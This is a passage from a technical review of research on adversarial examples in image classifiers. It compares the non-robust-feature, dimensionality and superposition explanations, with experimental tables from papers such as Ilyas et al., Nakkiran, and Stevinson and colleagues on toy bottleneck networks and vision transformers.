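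The comparison is imperfect because the networks could not be identical. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues spaced out the weights of each convolution so that it covered the same part of the picture at every image size, but they kept the pooling windows at two by two. Each window keeps the largest of four neighbouring activations. The first window covers four different values in the smallest images, but in the largest it falls inside a single block, where all four values are identical unless an attack has made them differ.

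Correlation between pixels is a more serious confound. The copies within a block always have the same value during training, so the network doesn't learn how to respond when they differ, and an attacker can make them differ. Enlarging the images adds both inputs and directions in which the training data never vary, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) attributes adversarial vulnerability to those unused directions. Its experiments add grey borders to images of handwritten digits and clothing, and rescale photographs of dogs and churches to several resolutions. Vulnerability increased with the resolution of the photographs, while their intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways they vary, stayed almost constant. The photographs matter because they are not made of copied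 pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise found much the same dependence on dimension when they shrank real photographs instead of enlarging small ones.

Shafahi and colleagues, who also compared enlarged digits, concluded that dimension matters much less than the data distribution. Both conclusions can be true if dimension only slightly limits the best possible classifier but strongly affects the one that standard training finds.

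### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of a network's sensitivity to tiny input changes comes from non-robust features, which are fragile but do help predict the label.

A small example shows why training would favour such features. Suppose two classes differ in two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84% of the time, and the centre of each class is 1 unit from its boundary. The most accurate classifier uses both and gives the second 40 times as much weight. It is right 98.7% of the time, but a change of 0.125 is enough to flip its answer at the centre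 of a class. Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general problem and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between the distance measure that separates the classes and the one used to limit the attacker's changes.

To test whether real images contain such features, they built a training set in which only the adversarial perturbations could teach a network the right answers:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
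2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image. In the fixed version, this is always the next class in the list, so every bird gets the target "cat" and every cat gets "deer".
3. Use PGD to change the image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Relabel the changed image with the target class. To a person, it is still a bird, now wrongly labelled "cat".
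5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In another version, they drew the target at random, so that the visible content had almost no connection with the label. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, with these accuracies on unaltered test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
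|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy is the strongest evidence, although it is the lowest for CIFAR-10. Every image labelled "cat" in that training set shows a bird. A network that learned from the visible content would label test birds as cats and test cats as deer, and would score close to zero, while guessing would score 10%. The network must have learned to recognise cats from perturbations that people can hardly see.

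The random-target set is weaker evidence than the fixed-target set, because a perturbation can also carry a faint trace of robust, visible features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target set, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-target set. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target result.

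Shared features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, accepted this result but showed that other adversarial examples behave differently. His attack on a network f also uses ten other networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. It minimises

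loss(f, x, target class) + average over the ten networks of loss(x, correct class)

The first term makes f give the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks' answers correct. Most of the networks will probably respond to a pattern that is useful for predicting the target class, so the second term steers the attack away from such patterns. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of adversarial example. "Shifted labels" in the table are the wrong labels that a network would give if it had learned from the visible content.

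| Attack | Fools f | Fools a newly trained network | New network's accuracy, correct labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

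Networks trained on the new examples ignored the perturbations and learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. The attack was designed to avoid patterns that other networks recognise, so its examples were likely to transfer poorly. Surprisingly, it still fooled f almost every time within the same budget. Removing every useful non-robust feature from a dataset might therefore still leave a network easy to attack. The remaining weaknesses differ from one random starting point to the next. One possible source of these differences is how each network happens to pack its features, though Nakkiran did not test this.

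Nakkiran also built a problem whose data contains no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values centred on −1 and +1, a linear classifier can withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a standard ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. To fit a wrongly labelled image, the network has to change its prediction between that image and nearly identical images with correct labels, which requires a steep function. The effect required both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

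In their response, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They saw the poor transfer of Nakkiran's examples as further evidence that transfer depends on shared useful features. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the two titles suggest. It concerns how much of ordinary vulnerability comes from useful features and how much from other sources, which neither side measured.

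### Removing the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether standard training produces a robust network when the data lacks the fragile patterns. They could not edit the patterns out directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the network's second-to-last layer. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. As a result, the features that the robust network uses match the label, while anything left over from the random image is unrelated to it. As a control, they made another dataset the same way using an ordinary network.

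| Training | Unaltered images | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%, so standard training does not always produce a fragile network. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain, because attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps and a loss based on logits lowered robust accuracy by at most two percentage points. The control rules out the filtering process itself as the cause.

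Even so, the filtered images gave much less robustness than adversarial training did, and the filter came from adversarial training. The experiment also does not rule out superposition as a cause of vulnerability, because a dataset with fewer useful patterns gives a network fewer features to represent. Filtering could therefore reduce interference between features as well as remove fragile signals. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to measure or control how densely the network packs its features.

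*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful across training methods. It compares four methods, including self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels. Robust features remained as useful as natural ones across all four. Non-robust features extracted by attacking label-trained networks became largely useless in the self-supervised ones, which suggests that they are shortcuts suited to one kind of training. Robust datasets were also not enough to make networks robust under every training method.

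### How much of input space a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied all possible inputs instead of a training set. They defined a class's perceptual manifold as the set of inputs to which a network assigns that class a probability above 90%. If the manifold for "cat" extends through nearly all of image space, any picture of a dog should lie close to some point in it.

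To sample the region, they started from images of random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They then followed the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passed 90%. With up to a million samples, they calculated the variance λ along each principal direction, and from these the participation ratio:

(sum of the λ's)² / (sum of the squared λ's)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

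The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's regions had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results, and its region for a string of gibberish was about as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". The title's "exponential misalignment" refers to these gaps, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

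Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies under AutoAttack. The more robust networks had regions that were lower-dimensional and farther from random noise, with a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. Samples from most networks looked like noise to people, even those from a network with 43% robust accuracy. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable animals for a few classes, which had the lowest participation ratios (80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses).

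All 18 networks have the same 3,072 inputs and are tested on the same images, so a dimension that varies from about 3,060 to 250 among them must be a property of the networks. Salvatore and colleagues also distinguish this dimension from the number of inputs and the dimension of the data. The result therefore counts against an explanation based on input geometry alone.

Strictly speaking, every region above the 90% threshold has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so any image above the threshold is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above it. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends on where they started. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a tiny change to noise is enough to make a network confident, its samples will still be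 almost pure noise, and their participation ratio will be close to that of pure noise. The high dimension and the short distance are then largely the same observation, so their correlation is weaker support for the theory than it first appears.

The distances from noise to the region are more direct evidence, since they also predict the distances from real photographs, which were slightly shorter but ranked the networks in much the same way. But nobody changed the dimension of a region while holding the rest of the network fixed. The 18 networks differ in design, data and training method, and adversarial training could lower the dimension as a by-product of making a network robust.

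The proposed causal link comes from a simplified model that treats the region as an ellipsoid placed at random in image space. In this model, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid is low-dimensional to about 50 when it is full-dimensional. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the largest L2 change possible within the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 is 1.7. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but does not explain why successful attacks are so small.

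### Training on more images

More training data might reduce vulnerability by revealing which patterns are reliable. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the share of each model's correctly classified images that it got wrong after an attack. On average, this share fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data.

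Most of that benefit may come from model size, because developers tend to train larger models on larger datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times more data lowered the attack success rate by only 0.46 points, while a model ten times larger lowered it by 12.5 points. Accounting for model size reduces the estimated benefit of data over the full range of dataset sizes from about 13 points to 2. The selection of images also seemed to matter. The most robust model, from the DINOv2 family, was trained on 142 million curated images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but did not improve on it.

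Unlike the small perturbations in the other experiments, these attacks can change the image by any amount, and they do not use gradients. They include colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, blurring and other corruptions, and artistic renderings. A model could resist all of them and still fail under PGD, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. For small perturbations, they cite a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, which found that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under strong gradient attacks rose with both network size and the number of synthetic training images. Accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

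## Small networks in which superposition is set by hand

The filtering experiment of Ilyas and colleagues could not separate the effect of fragile patterns from that of packing. In small constructed networks, called toy models, an experimenter can choose how many features the data contain and how many dimensions the network has for them, and can read each feature's direction directly from the weights.

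### Interference between features

Suppose a layer gives each feature i a direction vᵢ of length 1. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ, the layer's activation vector h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read out feature j, the network takes the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the strength of feature j, and the rest is interference. The dot product vⱼ · vᵢ is 0 when the two directions are at right angles, 1 when they coincide and −1 when they are opposite. When a layer has more features than dimensions, some of these dot products must be nonzero.

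Overlapping directions are useful only if the network can still recover the features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes recovery part of its definition of superposition. In an antipodal pair, two features that are never negative share one dimension in opposite directions, so that h = a₁ − a₂. As long as only one is active at a time, a ReLU applied to h recovers the first, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the second. This works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, because the two are then rarely active together.

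A network can also subtract a small threshold before the ReLU, which sets weak interference to zero. An attacker can exceed this threshold by changing many features slightly. Suppose 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the threshold is 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target's readout, which the threshold removes. Raising all 50 by 0.05 adds 0.25, so the network detects a feature that is absent. As in the sign attack, small changes add up, but here the overlaps between features determine which changes help the attacker.

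### Four classes in two dimensions

In a simple example, a network receives four numbers, each of them evidence for one class, and has to name the class with the most evidence. Its hidden layer has only two dimensions, so it places class 1 at (1, 0) and class 3 opposite it at (−1, 0), and class 2 at (0, 1) and class 4 opposite it at (0, −1). Given the input (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), the layer holds (0.8 − 0.1, 0.6 − 0.1) = (0.7, 0.5). Class 1 scores 0.7 and class 2 scores 0.5, so the network correctly names class 1.

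An attacker now lowers the first and last entries by 0.05 and raises the other two by 0.05. The input becomes (0.75, 0.65, 0.15, 0.05), the layer holds (0.6, 0.6), and classes 1 and 2 are tied. Any further change in the same direction makes class 2 win, although class 1 still has the most evidence. With four dimensions, one for each class, class 1 would still lead by 0.75 to 0.65 after the same attack, because the changes to the third and fourth entries would not affect the scores of the first two classes.

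The effect grows as more classes share the two dimensions. The following distances are for an input with evidence of strength 1 for a single class, with no limits on the values an attacker may use. If every class has its own dimension, the nearest tie between that class and another is an L2 distance of 0.71 away. The distance falls to 0.50 with four classes spread evenly over two dimensions, and to 0.19 with eight. With eight classes, the input at the tie still has 0.96 units of evidence for the correct class and at most 0.09 for any other.

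These errors also occur without an attacker. The four-class network misclassifies the input (0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0) because the evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1 to 0.5. If the data are sparse, such inputs are rare and test accuracy stays high, but they lie close to ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues found the same pattern on the spheres, where errors were rare but always close to ordinary inputs.

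Overlap causes errors only when the resulting interference affects two competing classes differently. For example, if three classes point 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, every pair has a dot product of −½, and the score of each class is 1.5 times its own evidence minus half the total evidence. The total is the same for all three, so the class with the most evidence always wins, and no attack can change the answer without changing the correct label.

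### The first toy models

The proposal that interference might explain adversarial examples comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard. The paper's network is trained to reconstruct its input rather than classify it. It compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then estimates the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), using the same weights W in both steps. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

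The researchers controlled superposition by varying how sparse the features were. When features were dense, the network gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and did not represent the rest. As features became sparser, it represented more of them, arranged at first in antipodal pairs and later in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

To measure vulnerability, Elhage and colleagues allowed changes to the input of up to 10% of the average input's L2 norm. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs because most ReLUs were at zero and masked the gradient. They therefore calculated the best attack on each output directly from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

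Much of that close fit follows from algebra. Without superposition, the weights connecting the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are roughly (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap. An attack of a given length can move the output by an amount proportional to the length of this weight vector. If all feature directions have length 1, the vector's squared length is the reciprocal of what Elhage and colleagues call the feature's dimensionality, the share of a dimension devoted to that feature. A feature in an antipodal pair has half a dimension, so its squared length is 2. Denser packing must therefore increase the squared error that an attack can cause, as long as the output is above the ReLU's cut-off.

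Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of practical networks, since other theories explain that vulnerability without it. They also found that training the toy network on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks with a norm 80% as large as the input's.

### A classifier with a bottleneck

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a classification task much like the four-class example. The input consists of k blocks of numbers, one block per class. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the input linearly into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, then computes a linear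 score w_c · h for each class c. With m smaller than k, the classes have to share dimensions, yet the networks reached more than 95% accuracy.

A formula determines the correct label, so the researchers could recompute it after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

They then derived the best possible attack. Suppose the attacker wants class t to overtake the correct class s. A change δ in the input moves h by Wₑδ, so the score of t relative to s rises by

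(w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ = g · δ, where g = Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, with equality only when they point the same way. The best attack of L2 length ε is therefore ε · g/‖g‖.

Each entry of g is the dot product of one input's direction in the layer with w_t − w_s. In the four-class example, g is (−1, 1, 1, −1) for an attack from class 1 to class 2, which matches the input changes used in that example. If each class had its own dimension, g would be (−1, 1, 0, 0), so the attack involves the inputs of the unrelated classes 3 and 4 only because of superposition.

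Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the changes that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, whereas random directions scored about 0. The last two figures were the same when they added a ReLU and a bias to the output. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, matched the formula much less closely, with a similarity of 0.55 on the largest network.

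An independent group repeated these experiments with its own code, as part of the project that produced Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*, a collection of retrained image networks. When the group ran PGD until it found the most damaging change, instead of stopping when the answer first flipped, the similarity rose to 1.00 for all three sizes. The group also tried a harder baseline than random directions, keeping only the random changes that fooled the network. Those scored between 0.21 and 0.64, well below PGD.

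The agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network g is the gradient of the gap between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. The replicators found that targeted attacks matched the formula just as well in networks without compression, even though those attacks failed to produce an adversarial example. The match therefore confirms that the formula describes the attacks, but showing that superposition causes the vulnerability requires experiments that change the amount of packing.

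### Packing more classes into the same space

Stevinson and colleagues set the amount of superposition by keeping the number of dimensions at 2 or 5 and adding classes. The table gives robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.2, along with the replicators' figures.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
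| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

In every column, robust accuracy falls as classes are added. This trend alone cannot rule out input geometry as the cause, because each added class also adds inputs and another wrong class for the attacker to promote. Across columns, a network with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2% robust accuracy, while one with eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1%. The first network has more classes but packs them less tightly. The replication shows the same contrast, with 70.5% against 18.7%. On this task, packing matters much more than the number of classes or inputs.

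The original paper also reports that extra dimensions improve robustness when the number of classes per dimension stays the same. This finding is less certain, because the original figures show it in three rows of the table but the replication shows it clearly only in the last.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the training and the attack. The replicators trained the two-dimensional networks for 20,000 steps, four times as long as in the original work, and they credit the extra training for the higher robust accuracy. This is weak evidence that longer training makes even such a small network more robust. With five dimensions, their figures were mostly lower, which they attribute to a stronger attack with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The original paper describes such restarts, but the replicators found them missing from the released code.

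### Why the uncompressed network is so robust

When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to one another. Stevinson and colleagues then attacked it 1,000 times, at several budgets, and every attack failed. This seems to be the strongest evidence that superposition caused the vulnerability, because the attacks stopped working when there was no superposition.

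Part of the result is built into the task. The correct label is defined as the class with the largest sum, and an uncompressed linear network can calculate those sums exactly. Its answer then matches the correct label on every possible input, so no attack can change one without changing the other. In the four-class example, a change of length 0.15 would be enough to make the uncompressed network answer "class 2", but class 2 would then have the largest sum and so be the correct label. Tests on photographs usually keep the original label, and under that rule the same change would count as a successful attack.

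The control therefore shows that compression introduces errors into a task that a network could otherwise perform perfectly. Image classification differs because nobody can write down a formula for the correct labels and no network computes them exactly. An image classifier can also be fragile without any superposition, as the single neuron is in the example with 100 clusters.

The robust accuracy of 92.0% for five classes in five dimensions also seems inconsistent with a complete absence of successful attacks. Some of the remaining 8.0% may be inputs that the network misclassified before any attack, and training may not have made the directions perfectly orthogonal. The replication's 97.3% suggests that the true figure is closer to the ideal.

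Another limit, which Shi and colleagues note, is that the control removes superposition by widening the layer relative to the number of classes. No experiment could avoid this by keeping the width and the number of features fixed, because the layer would have too few dimensions to put every direction at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues partly address this limit with a further test, in which they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others while the rest remained in superposition. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

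Together, these experiments show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability in the arrangements these networks learned. Stevinson and colleagues claim only this, and say explicitly that superposition is not necessary for a network to be vulnerable.

### When attacks transfer

The toy model also offers an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Applying the same rotation or reflection to every direction in a network leaves the dot products between directions unchanged, and therefore g as well. Two networks therefore have identical best attacks if their arrangements of classes differ only by a rotation or reflection, but not if the arrangements differ in other ways, even if both networks are equally accurate.

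Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to be active together. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs. The similarity figures below are for six classes in two dimensions and measure how well the overlaps between classes agree between networks.

| Which inputs are active together | Similarity of arrangement | Attacks that transfer |
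|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes linked in a ring, each with its neighbours | 0.92 | 98% |

The networks in the first row all learned the same task from the same useful inputs, but almost none of their attacks transferred. Sharing useful inputs is therefore not enough for transfer in this setting, which bears on the rival explanation from non-robust features. The result also suggests a possible source of Nakkiran's non-transferring adversarial examples, since networks that pack the same features differently have different weaknesses.

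The replicators found the same ordering, though the size of the effect differed for the linked classes. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that a network keeps classes that are often active together at right angles to reduce interference, but in the replication this held only when the layer had room to spare. In a two-dimensional layer with six classes, linked classes moved towards each other, and with strong links each pair merged into a single direction. Elhage and colleagues had reported a similar order of preference in their own networks, with right angles first, then closely aligned directions, and finally a merger.

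### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first tested how changing superposition affected robustness, then tested the reverse.

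The first experiment used 30 networks trained on data of different sparsity. The attack on each network added a little random noise, to avoid gradient masking, and then took a single gradient step. The more features a network stored per dimension, the more vulnerable it was. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99, although the algebra above makes a figure near 1 unsurprising.

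The one exception was a dip in vulnerability to the gradient attack when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip. It may occur because a feature in such a pair interferes with only one other, and always negatively, so the ReLU removes the interference whenever the other feature is absent. The dip shows that the number of features per dimension does not determine vulnerability by itself.

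The experiment also varies the number of active features along with superposition, because sparser data contain fewer of them. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their finding, since with fewer active features, more ReLUs are at zero and block the attack. That is plausible, but the bottleneck classifier provides cleaner evidence because its experimenters could change the packing without changing the sparsity.

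In the second experiment, the researchers used adversarial training, with half the loss from unaltered inputs and half from attacked ones. At a given sparsity, the resulting networks were less vulnerable than ordinary ones and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks that the researchers examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. An attack on the ordinary network activated many interfering features, while an attack on the robust network activated hardly any more features than an unaltered input did.

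Gorton and Lewis attribute this to a change in the training objective. Standard training keeps interference low on average, over inputs where few features are active together, but adversarial training has to keep it low in the worst case, which it can do most reliably by reducing the overlaps.

Both experiments measure superposition as the sum of the squared weights in W divided by the number of dimensions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, point out that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes this number without changing the directions. This is less of a problem here than elsewhere, because the network uses W both to compress and to rebuild its input and so cannot rescale it freely. But a fall in the measure could still reflect shorter directions as well as fewer features.

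More importantly, the second experiment does not show that reducing superposition made the networks robust. Adversarial training could improve robustness in some other way and reduce superposition as a side effect. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others with the same number of features per dimension, which fits the case of three classes 120 degrees apart.

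### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposes one such side effect: adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition.

Elimadi, an independent researcher, used the same network of 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the test data, the 30 features labelled "robust" in advance had their values multiplied by 6.0, and the 70 labelled "non-robust" had theirs multiplied by 0.2. A feature counted as dropped if its vector in the trained network was shorter than 0.01.

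At all four levels of sparsity tested, adversarial training dropped the 70 features labelled non-robust and kept the other 30. At the two highest levels, standard training on the same data dropped none, so the faintness of the non-robust features alone did not make a network ignore them. The 30 remaining features still outnumbered the 20 dimensions, so adversarial training reduced superposition without removing it.

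The experiment's design made this striking match likely. The attack could change an input by 10% of the average input's length. With these multipliers, that is more than four times the largest value a non-robust feature takes, so an attacker could erase an active one or make an inactive one appear active. The non-robust features also contributed little to the network's loss. Because the loss is the squared error, leaving out an active robust feature increases it about 900 times as much as leaving out an active non-robust one. The experiment therefore cannot show whether adversarial training dropped the non-robust features because they were fragile or because they were unimportant.

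The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe differ in this respect because they are useful enough to teach a network the correct labels. Elimadi acknowledges that a reconstruction task can only approximate them. Another weakness is that the paper covers only the range of sparsity levels in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than standard training did. The paper also reports that dropped features had more harmful interference than the ones the network kept, but a direction of almost zero length is weak evidence of how the network uses a feature.

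If Elimadi's account is right, it weakens the case for superposition as the main cause of vulnerability. Losing fragile features would make a network both more robust and less crowded, so vulnerability and crowding would fall together even if interference contributed little to the vulnerability. The toy experiments would then have the same ambiguity as the filtered photographs, where removing fragile patterns may also have reduced crowding. Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features, either. Bereska and colleagues found that their estimate of this number rose as robustness improved in some trained networks.

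## Tests of the superposition account in image and language networks

In a toy network, an experimenter can see every feature and choose how tightly to pack them. Neither is possible in a full-size network, because nobody has a complete list of its features. The last layer of a classifier is a partial exception, because it has one known feature per class and each class's direction is a row of the layer's weights. Stevinson and colleagues therefore repeated their bottleneck experiment on the last layer of real image classifiers.

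### Narrowing the last layer

The researchers mainly used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them through a stack of layers. They inserted a linear layer with m dimensions just before the class scores. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so m = 2 forces ten class directions to share a plane, while m = 10 provides enough dimensions for all of them. They trained five networks at each width and attacked them with PGD, using an L∞ budget of 2/255.

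Many ordinary networks already have a bottleneck just before their final layer. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions. The language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from 4,096 dimensions.

In the toy networks, the best attack also changed the evidence for unrelated classes, by amounts that depended on how their directions overlapped. To look for this pattern in photographs, Stevinson and colleagues compared two lists with one entry per class. The latent-space profile uses only the last layer's weights. For an attack from class s to class t, its entry for class c is

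r(c) = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

where w_c is the direction of class c. The input-space profile uses the attack itself. If g_c is the gradient of class c's score with respect to the pixels and δ is the change to the image, the entry is

a(c) = g_c · δ

which estimates how much the attack raises or lowers that score. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", a pattern that the latent profile predicted.

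The researchers averaged the correlation between the two lists over all successful attacks. They excluded classes s and t because every attack lowers the score of one relative to the other, which would have inflated the correlation.

| Dimensions divided by classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
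| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The profiles matched better in narrower layers, partly because the latent profile is almost flat at full width. For the vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions was 0.61 at m = 2 and 0.12 at m = 10. The first value is what ten directions spread evenly around a circle would give, and the second is close to the 0.11 expected for ten directions spread as evenly as possible in nine or more dimensions. In the second arrangement every pair overlaps equally, so the overlaps cancel in the difference w_t − w_s, as they do for three classes 120 degrees apart. The formula then predicts almost no effect on other classes, so there is little for the input profile to match.

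Networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes in much the same way, with similar classes such as cats and dogs close together. When Stevinson and colleagues instead adapted a network already trained on 14 million images, it made almost no errors on CIFAR-10, and its classes were evenly spaced but in a different order each time. The shared arrangement therefore seems to depend on which classes are hard for a network to tell apart.

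### Why the profiles match

The chain rule of calculus makes the two profiles similar in any network whose earlier layers treat directions evenly. Let h be the activations of the narrow layer, and let J be the matrix of slopes of h with respect to the pixels. The score of class c is w_c · h, so its gradient g_c is Jᵀw_c. An attack that raises the score of t relative to s as steeply as possible changes the image in the direction Jᵀ(w_t − w_s). Putting both into the definition of the input profile gives

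a(c) ∝ w_cᵀ J Jᵀ (w_t − w_s)

This is the latent profile with JJᵀ in the middle. If the earlier layers amplify every direction in the narrow layer equally, JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the correlation is exactly 1. Real attacks match this formula only approximately, because PGD takes many steps and, under an L∞ budget, uses only the sign of the gradient.

This derivation holds regardless of why the network is fragile. If every slope in J were ten times as large and the scores stayed the same, an attacker would need a change only about a tenth as long, but the correlation would be the same. A network whose steep slopes come from non-robust features in the photographs could still have perfectly matching profiles. The correlation therefore describes the form of an attack, including which unrelated classes it disturbs, but does not identify the cause of the fragility.

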